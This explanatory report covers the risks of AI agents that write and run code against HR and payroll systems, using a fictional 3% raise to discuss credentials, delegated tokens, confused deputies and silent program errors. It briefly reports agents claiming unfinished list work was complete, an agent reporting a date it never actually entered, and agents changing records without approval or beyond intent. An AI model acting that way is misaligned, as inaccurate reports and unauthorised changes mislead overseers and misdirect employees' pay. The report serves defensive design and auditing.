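# AI agents that write and run code against HR and payroll systems: the risks of unreviewed changes and how to limit them

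## Payroll systems, their APIs and agents that write code

Employers use HR and payroll systems to keep employment records and pay staff. Other programs have exchanged data with these systems for decades. Since about 2024, those programs have included AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out steps in other software to fulfil a request. For example, a user can type a request to change salaries, and the agent changes them. Some agents can only choose from a list of operations that people drew up beforehand (a fixed action set), while others write and run a program for each request (generated code). Both kinds can make unwanted changes because the code is faulty, someone has manipulated the agent, or the agent has permissions that nobody meant to give it.

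The example throughout is an invented employer with 1,200 staff in the United States. It pays them monthly, $5,000 gross on average, so a month's payroll is $6 million. In late October, someone in HR asks the agent to "apply the approved 3% raise to the 80 people in Support from 1 November". If Support staff earn the company average, the raise adds $150 a month per person, or $12,000 a month in total. The raise has been approved, but nobody has yet approved the 80 specific entries in the system needed to apply it.

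### From a record to a payment

The system stores each employee's personal details (name, address, Social Security number), job (title, department, manager, start date), pay rate, bank account for wages, tax settings, and deductions such as health insurance. Some employers keep all of this in one product. Others keep employment records in an HR system and send them to separate payroll software or an outside provider, so a wrong record in the HR system is copied to payroll at the next transfer.

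A pay run turns these records into payments. During the month, HR staff, managers and employees enter changes such as new hires, leavers, hours, raises and new bank accounts. Changes entered after the cut-off wait for the next run or need a special correction. The software calculates gross pay and subtracts taxes and other deductions to get net pay. Payroll staff check the result, mostly by looking at exceptions and comparing totals with the previous month, and someone with authority approves it. The employer then sends a file of payments to its bank or payroll provider, usually a day or more before payday. Somebody can overwrite a wrong salary until the cut-off, but after the transfer the employee has already received the wrong pay, with tax withheld on the wrong amount.

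Every change to pay also has an effective date, the date from which it applies, which may differ from the day someone enters it. Suppose HR enters a raise from $5,000 to $5,150 on 20 October, effective 1 November. The October run still pays $5,000 and the November run pays $5,150. If HR enters the same raise on 5 December, after November's payday, payroll software will typically add the missing $150 to December's pay. So an entry with a future date can have no visible effect for weeks, and one with a past date leads to back pay in the next run.

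In larger systems, a pay change starts a business process, a sequence of steps that the employer has configured for that kind of event. For example, an HR partner submits the change, a senior manager approves it, and the compensation team must also agree if the raise exceeds, say, 5%. Only then does the software record the new salary. Employers can exempt some changes, or changes from some sources, from some of these steps. They might exempt bulk imports, for instance, to avoid approving 1,200 annual raises one by one. An auditor therefore has to check the configuration to see whether an agent's changes go through the same steps as changes a person types in.

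### APIs, tools and MCP

Programs read and change records in another system through its API, rather than through the screens people use. With each call, a program presents a credential, such as a key or token, that identifies the account it acts for. That account may belong to a person or to the program itself, which greatly affects what the agent can reach. A credential's scope is the part of the API it gives access to, such as "read worker profiles" or "change compensation". Scopes often specify a kind of record rather than a group of people, so a credential that can change salaries in Support can also change them in Finance unless someone has narrowed it further.

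A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to read or change payroll records. A tool is one operation that developers offer to the agent, with a name, a description and defined inputs. Varda and Pai describe how a tool call works in *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post from the network company Cloudflare. Developers train the model to produce a special marker, then a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs, then a closing marker. The program around the model stops the generation there, parses the message, makes the call and returns the result to the model as text. Because this ordinary program stands between the model's output and the payroll system, people can write rules into it to limit what the agent does.

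Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools and data to agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched it in November 2024. An MCP server publishes its tools with their documentation, and an MCP client, on the agent's side, reads the list and makes the calls. Varda and Pai praise the standard mainly for its uniformity, which lets an agent use a server whose developers have never heard of that agent. In payroll this is also a drawback, because whoever wrote the tool for changing bank details can assume nothing about the agents that will call it.

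The model usually has no direct access to the credential. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a platform that stores a user's tokens in a vault and adds the right one to each connection. This stops the model from leaking the token but does not limit what the agent does with the access it provides.

### One request, two paths

On the first path, the agent has two tools, here given the invented names `find_workers` and `change_base_pay`. It calls `find_workers` with the department "Support", which returns 80 names and salaries to its context, the text that the model works from. For each person in turn, the model computes the new salary, calls `change_base_pay` with the employee number, amount and date, and reads the confirmation. This takes 81 calls in total, each a separate message with its values visible.

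On the second path the agent writes something like this and runs it:

```
staff = hr.find_workers(department="Support")
for person in staff:
    new_pay = round(person.monthly_pay * 1.03, 2)
    hr.change_base_pay(person.id, new_pay, effective="2026-11-01")
print(len(staff), "records changed")
```

The program runs in an execution environment, preferably a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses it can reach. It makes the same 81 API calls, probably within seconds. Only the last line of output, "80 records changed", returns to the model, so the names and salaries never enter its context. If the search had returned 83 people because three employees on loan to another team still had the Support code, the line would have read "83 records changed", and someone would have had to notice the number after the records had already been changed.

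On both paths there are four points at which a person or a rule can look.

| Point | 80 separate pay-change calls | One program with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything reaches the HR system | A person can confirm each call, with its employee, amount and date | A person can read the program, which contains a method and no names |
| At the connection to the HR system | A fixed rule can test each call | The same rule can test each call, provided the program has no other route to the API |
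| Inside the HR system | The business process can hold each change for an approver | The same, though 80 items may land in the approver's queue at once |
| Before payment | Payroll staff can review the calculated run | The same |

The main difference is in the first row. Someone who reads the loop learns how the agent will pick people and compute their pay, but not whom it will pick. Eighty separate confirmations would show the method only indirectly. The last row is weaker than it looks on either path, because the whole raise is 0.2% of the month's payroll, and ten raises too many would add $1,500 to a total of $6 million.

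In the rest of this report, an unreviewed action is a change that no person or fixed rule has checked individually before it takes effect. This applies however the agent makes the change. A single tool call that writes a salary straight into the record is unreviewed if nothing checks the entry first. When a program changes 80 salaries, the changes are reviewed if an approver looks at each one or a rule compares every entry with the approved list of names and the 3% figure. Management's approval of the raise and the instruction to the agent do not count as review, because both came before there were any entries to check.

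It is not always clear whether checking an entry against a fixed rule counts as review. A rule that the salary field must contain a number, for example, allows a 30% raise as readily as a 3% one. A rule should probably count as review only for the errors it could have stopped. The same entry can then be reviewed for the amount but not for whether it names the right person.

### Why developers moved to generated code

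The idea is older than MCP. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Xingyao Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed CodeAct, in which agents act by writing short Python programs instead of structured messages. They tested 17 language models and reported success rates up to 20% higher than with the usual formats.

The commercial push for agents that write code came in autumn 2025, and much of it concerned cost. Models process text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers commonly pay by the token. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a post of November 2025, describes two ways in which ordinary tool calls increase this cost. First, the definitions of all connected tools are loaded into the model's context at the start, so with thousands of tools the model may process hundreds of thousands of tokens before it reads the request. Second, intermediate results also pass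 through the model. In Anthropic's example, an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one system to another, and the text passes through the model twice, which may add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic adds that models are more likely to make mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data between calls, which is a serious risk when the data is a list of 80 salaries.

Anthropic's remedy is to present the tools as files of code. The agent opens only the files it needs, writes a program, and gets back only what the program prints. Anthropic says this cuts token usage in its example from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%, but the figure is illustrative and the post describes no measurement behind it. *Code execution with MCP*, from the industry analyst site AIMultiple, compared the two approaches and found a smaller reduction, from 775,000 total tokens to 175,000, or 77.4%. The model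 wrote 2.2 times as much output when it generated code.

How much of this applies to payroll depends on the agent. One that needs only five payroll tools would save little on tool definitions. *Code execution with MCP*, a post on the security blog mbgsec (2025), questions whether the technique suits simple agents that make two or three tool calls, which it considers the most common kind. Code would still help with the 80-person raise, since the loop spares the model 80 rounds of reading and writing, but an employer could get the same benefit from one well-tested tool that applies a percentage to a list.

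Cloudflare argues for letting agents write code on grounds of quality as well as cost. Varda and Pai report that agents handle more tools, and more complex ones, when they can write TypeScript (a programming language) to call them. Models have read real code from millions of open-source projects, they point out, whereas the tool calls in their training data are mostly contrived examples. A model may also struggle to choose the right tool when it is offered too many, or ones that are too complex. This is the experience of a company that sells the infrastructure for running such code. The post gives no figures, and it describes the models of 2025.

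In their design, the agent's only tool runs code. The code runs in a sandbox with no internet access and can reach outside it only by calling functions that represent the connected MCP servers. Every call goes first to a supervising program, which holds the access tokens and adds them. So a fixed rule can still check each of the 80 pay changes here, if someone writes one.

In *Code Mode*, a follow-up post, Carey introduced a server for Cloudflare's entire API and described the generated code as "a compact plan". Tomé and Curry, in a broadcast also titled *Code Mode*, report that the server covers more than 2,500 operations with two tools and about 1,000 tokens. When every tool took up context, developers had a reason to offer few of them, which also limited what the agent could do. Generated code removes that accidental limit, and for payroll this matters more than the saved tokens. An agent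 with access to the whole API can do whatever its credential allows unless someone deliberately sets a limit.

Generated code also has a substantial privacy advantage in payroll. Intermediate data stay in the execution environment by default, and Anthropic describes a variant in which the software replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before any data reach the model. An agent could update 80 bank accounts without any account number entering its context. However, the model cannot detect odd values in data that are kept out of its context.

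Anthropic acknowledges in its post that running agent-written code requires a secure execution environment with sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which adds operational overhead and security concerns that direct tool calls avoid. It advises developers to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits. It does not list human review before the code runs, although it does suggest that agents save working code for reuse. mbgsec raised this point, asking why a model that writes its own tools should be allowed to execute them immediately. New tools could go through review first, and the agent could then use the approved ones freely within set boundaries.

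### What is on offer in late 2026

Workday, which supplies HR and finance software to employers, has quickly turned this kind of access into a product. Workday (2026) announced its Agent-Ready Tools on 2 June and warned in the same release that one mistake in payroll "can mean a missed paycheck". Only early-access customers could use the tools then, according to ERP Today's *Gatekeeping Enterprise AI?* (2026). They have been generally available since 13 October, according to Blanco's *Workday headless* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The New Stack. Workday's chief technology officer, Gabe Monroy, said 275 of the tools read data and 54 write or delete it.

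These are named tools, so they belong to the first path. In an example from Workday's developer guide, an agent requests time off with one call, and Workday's software checks the balance, routes the approval and updates the record. Workday says the agent works within the logged-in user's identity, and that rules, approvals and the audit trail stay on Workday's side. To illustrate this, Monroy demonstrated an agent on a home-made MCP server, which he says Workday often finds at its customers. The agent moved the wrong employee to another team without any approval. With Workday's own server, the same requests returned only what the user was allowed to see. Blanco is right to advise caution, because Workday built the demonstration to promote its product and he found no independent test.

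Even when a vendor supplies a list of named tools, an agent may use them by writing code instead of calling them one at a time. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes a gateway that gathers several MCP servers behind one address and can replace all their tools with a single tool that runs code. The feature is on by default on every portal, and a client selects it by adding a parameter to the address. An employer that routes its HR server through such a gateway may therefore have an agent that writes code against its HR system without having bought one. An agent that has a command line, network access and a payroll credential can also call the payroll API directly, without MCP. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, writes that he no longer uses MCP at all with coding agents because he finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective.

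Workday is also building its own agents. In a release of 14 October, Workday (2026) said that its Payroll Agent will spot missing pay data before a run, and that customers decide which actions an agent takes alone and which need review. A customer that switches review off without putting another rule in its place lets the agent act unreviewed. Bersin, an HR industry analyst, counts more than 1,200 customers that register and observe agents in Workday's central directory in *The Reinvention of Workday*. Other companies sell connectors to the same data. StackOne advertises 128 ready-made actions for reading and writing in Workday, and Composio promises access to HR, payroll and recruiting data in *How to integrate Workday MCP with Autogen*.

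Employees also build their own agents. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) summarises a September 2026 survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by the research firm Clutch. Of these workers, 64% had tried to build an agent, and nearly all of those said they had succeeded. The figure for access to employee or HR data was 49%, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all the agents or only of those with access to company data. In the same survey, 42% reported that their agent had deleted or changed something it should not have. These figures are self-reported, and "HR data" could mean a spreadsheet of holiday dates rather than the payroll system. Neither the survey nor the vendors' figures show how many agents run generated code against live payroll records.

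## Find out what the agent can reach and in whose name it acts

An employer's administrators can find out what its agents can change by looking up what each agent's credentials permit. They can record this in an access inventory, which lists each credential an agent can use and the operations, fields and workers' records it gives access to.

The instructions in the agent's prompt do not belong in this list. Suppose a developer writes "change pay only for staff in Support" in the prompt, but the generated program calls `hr.change_base_pay` with the employee number of someone in Finance. The HR system receives the employee number, an amount, a date and an access token, but not the prompt. If the account behind the token has permission to change pay in Finance, the system records the new salary, or sends it to an approver where the business process requires one. A good prompt makes this mistake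 rarer, but an auditor cannot use it to establish what the agent is unable to do.

A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can reach. If the agent runs code it generates, an auditor should assume it can do anything its credential permits, unless a program outside the sandbox holds the credential and filters the agent's calls.

### Drawing up the inventory

The details below come mostly from Workday, whose documentation is public and thorough, but the steps are the same for any HR system.

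1. List every credential the agent can use: tokens, keys and passwords in its own configuration, in the secret store, and in the settings of each MCP server it connects to. For each one, note the account it belongs to, when it expires and who can disable it.
2. List the API operations that each account may call.
3. Mark each operation as a read or a write.
4. List the fields that each operation returns or changes.
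5. Write down which workers the account covers.
6. Test the list with calls that ought to fail.

The second step probably takes longest. In Workday, accounts belong to security groups, and a security policy gives those groups access to a domain, which is a container of reports, tasks and web service operations. According to *Integrations*, a chapter of a Workday training course, each policy lists its web service operations under "securable integrations". Policies can also have child policies, so a permission may give access to more than the domain's own page shows. In an example from another chapter, the domain for employees' beneficiaries contains 29 items, but its policy covers 71 actions and 39 reporting items.

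For integrations, Workday calls read permission Get and write permission Put, and Put includes Get. An administrator can accidentally grant write access by adding a group to an existing policy row that has both permissions. SailPoint's *GET and PUT Permission to Read and Write Security Group* uses separate read and write groups for one integration, which makes this mistake easier to spot. A pay change also needs permission to start the business process through a web service. That permission is in a business process policy, so an inventory built only from domains would leave it out.

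An operation's name is a poor guide to the data it can return. Microsoft's identity service copies worker records out of Workday using an operation called `Get_Workers`. Microsoft lists 46 sets of data that this operation can return, and its service requests seven of them by default, including personal and employment data. The other 39 include compensation, background checks, benefit enrolment, performance reviews and worker documents. A domain policy protects each set, so an administrator can block access to those the agent does not need. The payroll company ADP provides a separate set of APIs for sensitive fields such as birth dates and government identifiers, according to its *Workers Data Collection*.

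Write operations can be just as broad. Workday's *Request Compensation Change* describes the process the agent would use for the raise. This process can change an employee's compensation package, grade, rate of pay, salary amount or plans, and has a web service version for loading changes for many employees. A narrower action, Request Grade Change, alters only the grade, so the agent can't use it to give a raise. The agent therefore needs a permission that could also let it alter bonuses, unless administrators restrict the permission by component. Workday says they can, for example by letting a manager change salaries but not a bonus plan.

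An integration account can often reach every worker. In Workday, constrained security groups give access only to workers in assigned organisations, while unconstrained groups give access to everybody. Workday's course says that most integrations use unconstrained groups. Microsoft notes that its default setup steps let the integration account retrieve every worker, and describes constrained groups as the way to limit this.

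Workday's course has administrators test the integration by running it under its new account and comparing the data with what they extracted under a more powerful user's login. This finds missing permissions but not surplus ones, since an account with far too much access would pass. A second test, in a non-production copy of the system, should check that the account cannot do things it must not be able to do, such as reading a bank account number or changing the pay of someone in Finance.

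### Whose permissions count: Workday's two modes

Workday keeps a directory of agents called Agent System of Record. Each entry lists the agent's name, its skills, the API operations behind each skill, and the mode in which each skill runs, according to the company's July guide to AI features (Workday, 2026). The guide's sample agent has one skill, changing business titles, which uses three operations that read worker records, create the title change and check the login. When an administrator enables an agent's skills, Workday creates an account for the agent, called an Agent System User. The account stays disabled until someone activates the agent.

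In ambient mode the agent acts as itself, usually on a schedule or after a trigger, and Workday checks each call against the agent's own permissions. An administrator grants these by adding the agent's security group to the relevant policies. In delegate mode the agent acts for a person and has that person's permissions, but it can use only the skills the administrator has enabled. An agent that works in both modes has a separate account for each.

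In delegate mode, Workday makes two checks at run time. It first checks whether the user belongs to a group allowed to use the skill, which administrators set in the "Available To" field. It then checks whether the user has permission for the operations behind the skill, down to individual fields, as it would without an agent.

The guide illustrates the difference with a self-service agent available to the group Employee as Self. If the policy for the underlying operation also names that group, an employee's request succeeds. If the policy names only Managers, the employee can still open the agent and type the request, but the call fails. Conversely, an employee who has permission to create job requisitions cannot do so through a recruiting agent whose skill is open only to recruiters.

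The employer may want a call of this kind to fail, but to the employee the failure looks like a fault. An administrator who responds by adding Employee as Self to the operation's policy lets every employee in the group perform that operation, with or without the agent. Workday's View Security for Agent Skill report lists the policies behind each skill and is worth reading before anyone changes them.

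Agents from other companies, and those that customers build themselves, connect through Agent Gateway, a single entry point for each region. According to Workday's *Concept* page on the gateway, updated in August 2026, third-party agents must route their API calls through it under an Agent System User. The gateway gives access to all of Workday's public REST and SOAP operations (the two main styles of web API), its query language, and custom reports that customers have published as web services. The permissions of the agent or its user, together with the enabled skills, limit this access. An operation missing from the agent's registered skills should fail in delegate mode, and this makes a good case for the sixth step of the inventory.

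Workday's guide gives two lifetimes for a third-party agent's access token, 60 minutes in one place and four hours in others, so an auditor should check the expiry value on a real token. Even the shorter lifetime leaves ample time for misuse, because a program can change 80 salaries in seconds. Workday says it cannot detect stolen credentials on a customer's behalf. If the employer suspects a theft, it must disable the agent's client registration itself.

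### One login for everybody, or one for each user

The choice of account also matters in other companies' connectors. Redpanda's *Workday Managed MCP Server* (2026) describes one that was in beta in June and that the company warned against using in production. The connector logs in to Workday as an Integration System User, Workday's type of service account, and all its users share that account. It uses OAuth, a common access standard in which a program holds a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token for obtaining new ones. Redpanda tells administrators to choose a refresh token that never expires, because the stored copy would otherwise stop working.

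This connector offers one tool, which changes personal information such as date of birth or marital status. Its setup instructions specify the scope "Human Resources", plus any other areas the employer's processes touch. The tool limits the agent to these changes as long as the agent can use the credential only through the tool. Anyone who obtained the refresh token and password could do anything else the account's permissions allow, and that access would not expire. The inventory should therefore list everything the credential can reach alongside what the tool can reach. A later section covers agents that find credentials on their own.

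Redpanda's connector sends its calls to the customer's own Workday address under an Integration System User, whereas Workday wants third-party agents to use Agent Gateway and an Agent System User. According to Workday's guide, Integration System Users are not tied to the skills in its agent directory. An auditor who looks only in Agent System of Record could therefore miss an agent that changes employee records. The search should also cover Workday's lists of API clients and integration accounts.

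Employees sign in to Workato's *Workday End User MCP server* with their own Workday logins, so it doesn't use an Integration System User. The server has 12 tools for looking up profiles and reporting lines and for handling time off, and none involves pay. Its instructions set the refresh token to expire after 30 days, which is Workday's default. Administrators can choose anything from 1 to 365 days, or no expiry.

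During installation, Workato offers a choice between "User's connection" and "Your connection". The second uses the connection of whoever built the server, so all users would act with the builder's permissions. The auditor therefore has to check this setting, because the label "end user" does not establish whose permissions apply.

### How one token can name both the user and the agent

When each user signs in, the HR system can apply that user's permissions, but it may still be unable to tell a change the user typed from one the agent made. OAuth token exchange, defined in *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), addresses this by letting a program trade the tokens it holds for a new one that names both the user and the agent. In the following example, Maria, the HR partner for Support, asks the agent to apply the raise.

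1. Maria signs in to the application that runs the agent. The application receives a token that identifies her, which the standard calls the subject token.
2. The application also holds a token that identifies the agent, the actor token.
3. The application sends both to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It can specify the system where it will use the new token and the scope it wants.
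4. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Maria's token may contain a field called `may_act`, which names the party that is allowed to act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.
5. The server issues a new token. If it grants a different scope from the one requested, it must state this in the response.
6. The agent's program, or the supervising program that makes its calls, presents the new token to the HR system.

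The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "https://hr.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "raise-agent@example.com" },
  "scope": "workers.read compensation.write",
  "exp": 1793199600
}
```

The `aud` field names the system that should accept the token, `sub` is the person whose rights apply, `act` is the party using those rights, and `exp` is the expiry time. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They call it impersonation if the application sends only Maria's token in step 3, because the new token then has no `act` field and the HR system cannot tell the agent from Maria.

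Under the standard, exchanging Maria's original token does not cancel it. If the generated program can reach that token, it can use it to bypass the narrower scope of the new one, so the exchange should happen outside the sandbox. Cancelling the original does not necessarily cancel the new token either, which is a reason to make the new one expire soon. When one agent passes work to another, the token can record the whole chain, but the HR system may base its decision only on the user and the current agent. A chat agent that is not allowed to change pay could therefore hand Maria's request to one that is, and the HR system would not take the first agent's limits into account.

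In Workday's delegate mode, the platform similarly exchanges a user token together with an agent token. The resulting record names both the agent that made the change and the person it acted for. Other systems may not do the same. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards, including RFC 8693, define no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across the common token formats. His proposal is an individual draft and not yet a standard.

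The four arrangements compare as follows.

| Identity the agent uses | Whose permissions decide | Name on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account's, whoever asks | The service account |
| Agent's own account (ambient mode) | The agent's | The agent |
| User's token alone (impersonation) | The user's, within the token's scope | The user |
| User and agent together (delegation) | The user's, within the agent's skills or the token's scope | Both, if the HR system records the actor |

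### The confused deputy

A shared service account creates the same problem that led to an accident Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. The accident happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing data.

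Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that has broad permissions and uses them for someone who lacks them.

In the payroll example, suppose that Tom works in Support, earns $5,000 a month and isn't allowed to change salaries. His employer's HR assistant connects to the HR system through a single service account that can change pay for all 1,200 staff. Tom writes to the assistant, "My raise to $5,400 was agreed. Please enter it from 1 November."

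1. The chat application identifies Tom from his company login and passes his message to the model.
2. The model calls `change_base_pay` with Tom's employee number, the amount and the date.
3. The MCP server adds the service account's token to the call.
4. The HR system checks whether the service account may change Tom's pay. It may.
5. The new salary takes effect, or an approver receives a request that appears to come from the HR assistant.

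Tom may be honestly mistaken about what his manager agreed to. No component has malfunctioned, and no one has stolen a password. The extra $400 is too small to stand out in the month's total. The remaining safeguard is the approver in step 5, who may trust an entry from the HR assistant more than one from Tom.

With delegated access, the HR system checks Tom's permissions at the fourth step and refuses the call because he is not allowed to change salaries. It refuses even if the model treats what he says as true.

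Developers who keep the shared account can add their own checks, such as allowing only members of the HR department to ask for pay changes. This can work, but they have to write a rule for every operation and revise the rules whenever someone adds a tool. Hardy saw the rules for opening a file grow in the same way, until they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each new permission risked making a previously secure program insecure. He preferred to give the program a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and authorises the program to use it. The nearest equivalent here is a short-lived token issued for one user's request, with no broader credential to fall back on.

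An agent in ambient mode can also become a confused deputy. Suppose it enters pay changes from an online form that any employee can submit. The agent uses its own account's authority to enter values the employee chose. Workday's "Available To" check covers only skills in delegate mode, so the employer has to control who can submit the form and check what it contains.

### The limit of delegated access

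Delegated access stops Tom because Tom has few permissions. If a payroll administrator makes the request, the agent can use the administrator's permissions, which may cover bank accounts and tax settings for all 1,200 staff. The HR system will then accept a faulty program's changes to those records because the administrator is allowed to make them.

The exercises in Workday's training course run integrations under the login of an HR administrator called Logan McNeil, and the course notes that Logan has more access than the integrations need. Its remedy is a separate account with the minimum permissions. Such an account limits what an agent can reach, but anyone who can call the agent can use the account's access through it. A separate account therefore suits a scheduled job with a fixed input better than a chat assistant open to the whole company.

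An administrator's permissions may also include approving other people's changes. Workato's server has one tool that submits time-off requests and another that approves or rejects them, so a manager who signs in gives the agent both. If an agent had equivalent tools for pay and acted for someone allowed to submit and approve changes, one program might be able to submit the 80 raises and approve them.

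Jones and colleagues recognise that delegated rights can be abused, and suggest limiting the token's scope and lifetime. For the raise, a token that permits only reading worker records and changing compensation cannot be used to alter a bank account, and one that expires after an hour will be useless the next day. Such a token may still cover every worker, so it also matters which user authorises the agent. Workday describes a "user-as-self" sign-in for data connections that applies the authorising user's row-level restrictions. Under that kind of control, an agent authorised by an HR partner responsible only for Support could reach just those 80 people's records, while a payroll administrator's authorisation would add no such limit. An administrator who must use the agent could have a second login with fewer permissions.

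### The inventory for the 3% raise

For the fictional employer, the inventory below compares the access the raise requires with the access a broad HR credential gives. That credential belongs to an Integration System User in an unconstrained group. It has Get and Put access to the HR and compensation domains and permission to start compensation changes.

| | Needed for the raise | Opened by the broad credential |
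|---|---|---|
| Acts as | Maria, with the agent named as actor | A service account shared by all users |
| Expires | After one hour | Never |
| Workers it can read | 80 in Support | All 1,200 |
| Fields it can read | Employee number, department, current base pay | Any of the 46 data sets whose domains are open, including compensation, background checks, benefits and reviews |
| Workers it can change | 80 in Support | All 1,200 |
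| Fields it can change | Base pay and its effective date | Base pay, grade, package and bonus plans, plus personal details such as date of birth |
| Operations | One that finds workers, one that changes base pay | Every read and write operation under those domains and processes |
| Bank accounts | No access | No access, provided nobody has added the payroll domains (test this) |
| Monthly cost of a 3% raise for everyone in reach | $12,000 | $180,000 |

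The left-hand column is a target. An employer may not be able to configure all of it, but an administrator can make most of the changes. Replacing the shared account with Maria's delegated access fixes the first two rows and, if her role covers only Support, also reduces the number of workers the agent can reach. Restricting domains and compensation components shortens the lists of fields.

Permissions of this kind still cannot limit the agent to exactly what was requested. If Maria's role grants access by department code, it also covers anyone on loan to another team who still has the Support code. A permission to change base pay also does not limit the size of the raise.

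## Check for errors when the request is honest

The agent can write a faulty program even when Maria's request is honest, nobody has tampered with anything the agent reads, and the employer has granted exactly the access the raise requires. Most of the mistakes below leave valid code that runs to the end without an error message, and the HR system generally accepts a well-formed change from someone authorized to make it.

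If everyone in Support earns $5,000 a month, the correct result is 80 salaries of $5,150 from 1 November, a monthly payroll of $6,012,000 and no other change.

### Five wrong versions of the same raise

| Error | Salaries afterwards | Difference from the approved raise | Program's last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department filter is missing | 1,200 people at $5,150 | $168,000 a month too much | "1200 records changed" |
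| The raise goes through twice | 80 people at $5,304.50 | $12,360 a month too much | "80 records changed" |
| The program reads only the first page of 50 names | 50 people at $5,150, 30 still at $5,000 | $4,500 a month too little | "50 records changed" |
| The effective date is 1 October | 80 people at $5,150, a month early | $12,000 too much, once | "80 records changed" |
| A monthly figure goes into an annual field | 80 people at about $429 a month | $377,667 a month too little | "80 records changed" |

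The model may see only the last column, and in three of the five rows it reads exactly as it should.

Using the wrong parameter name can remove a filter. If the program sends `dept="Support"` but the parameter is called `department`, some APIs return an error, while others ignore the unknown parameter and return records for the whole company. Limiting the program's access to Support would contain this mistake. Without that limit, payroll staff would probably notice that the total was $6,180,000, 2.8% more than they expected, provided they checked it before the bank file went out.

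APIs usually return long lists in pages, with a marker for fetching the next page. A program that ignores the marker gives raises to 50 people and leaves out the other 30. The payroll total is then too low by less than 0.1%, so the first person to notice may be an employee reading a payslip. Shepard and Salimans (2026) saw a related problem in *AutomationBench*, where agents working through lists of emails or sales leads often handled some items correctly and then summarised the job as if they had finished it.

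An agent can cause a date error by leaving the date out. If a call to Redpanda's Workday connector has no effective date, Workday uses today's date. That connector doesn't change pay, but if a pay tool had the same default, a raise due on 1 November but entered on 28 October would start four days early. This would cost about $1,550 if the employer pays part-months by the day. An agent may also notice a wrong date and still leave it in place. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software through its screens, describes an agent that noticed a wrong date on a bill at step 124 and tried to correct it, but never checked whether the correction had worked. In its final report, at step 210, the agent gave the date it had meant to enter.

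A comparison of monthly totals can catch the annual-field error, because payroll falls by 6.1%. The reverse mistake, entering an annual salary of $61,800 in a monthly field, is worse because it would pay each of the 80 people a year's wages in November, about $4.5 million too much in total.

When names are ambiguous, an agent can calculate a change correctly and still apply it to the wrong people. If the search for "Support" also matches a 12-person IT Support team, the raise costs another $1,800 a month. A sample task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests for this kind of mistake. The customer database holds deals for Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation, and an agent that updates the wrong one fails.

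Other payroll errors come from misreading the source documents. *Interlock* (2026) compares two attempts by the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, at a payroll close with identical input files. In the weaker attempt, the agent recorded two hours' pending pay ($34.50) for one employee, where the documents implied 26 hours ($448.50). It also authorised a $35 refund based on an approval that was for a time correction, and left out a $1,760 cost entry. The other attempt handled all three items correctly, and the paper's judge passed it on 29 of 29 points. A separate audit of the files then found that both attempts had used a tax rate of 19.5% instead of the 22% required for off-cycle payments, an error that the judge's checklist had missed and that affects how much employees receive.

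### Why a retry can pay the raise twice

The doubled raise usually starts with a network fault.

1. The program sends the change for one employee.
2. The HR system records $5,150.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives.
4. The program gets a timeout error, just as it would if the request had never reached the HR system.
5. The program, or the model that reads the error, tries again.

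The effect of a retry depends on what the model repeats. If it repeats only the call that set the salary to $5,150, the salary stays at $5,150. Such a call is idempotent, which means that sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. But if the model runs the whole program again, `find_workers` returns $5,150 as current pay, and the loop writes $5,304.50, a total raise of 6.09% instead of 3%. If the connection failed halfway through the first run, the second run gives 40 people a double raise and the other 40 the correct one. That costs an extra $6,180 a month and is harder to notice, because half the salaries are correct.

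An API operation that accepts a percentage is even riskier, because each repeated call raises pay again. Writing an absolute salary avoids this, as long as the amount comes from a fixed list and isn't calculated from the current salary in the system.

```
# Unsafe to run twice: starts from current pay
new_pay = round(person.monthly_pay * 1.03, 2)

# Safe to run twice: reads a figure fixed at approval
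new_pay = approved_pay[person.id]
```

Writing absolute values can also cause errors, because it overwrites any salary change made after HR draws up the list. If someone in Support is promoted to $5,600 in the meantime, the program cuts her pay to $5,150. It can prevent this by making each write conditional, so that it changes the salary only if the current figure is still $5,000 and otherwise reports the conflict.

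Some changes, such as a $500 bonus, add an amount instead of setting a final value, so sending the same request twice pays $1,000. For these changes, the program needs an idempotency key, an identifier that it creates for each intended change and sends with the request. The receiving system stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of repeating the change.

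An idempotency key must identify the change itself, such as "November raise, employee 1042", so that a rerun produces the same key. A random key works for retries within one run, but an agent that writes a new program after a timeout will generate new keys, and the HR system will treat its retries as new requests. Systems may also discard keys after a while, so a retry the following week may not be protected. If the API doesn't support keys, the supervising program that makes the agent's calls could keep the list of keys.

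Redpanda's connector passes Workday's error messages back to the model so that it can retry or ask the user. This is reasonable when Workday has rejected a value. But a timeout doesn't show whether Workday saved the change, so the model should read the record before it writes anything. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) found that for eight of the nine models tested, repeating the same step after an error predicted failure, while looking up the correct value predicted success.

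### Testing on a copy with known records

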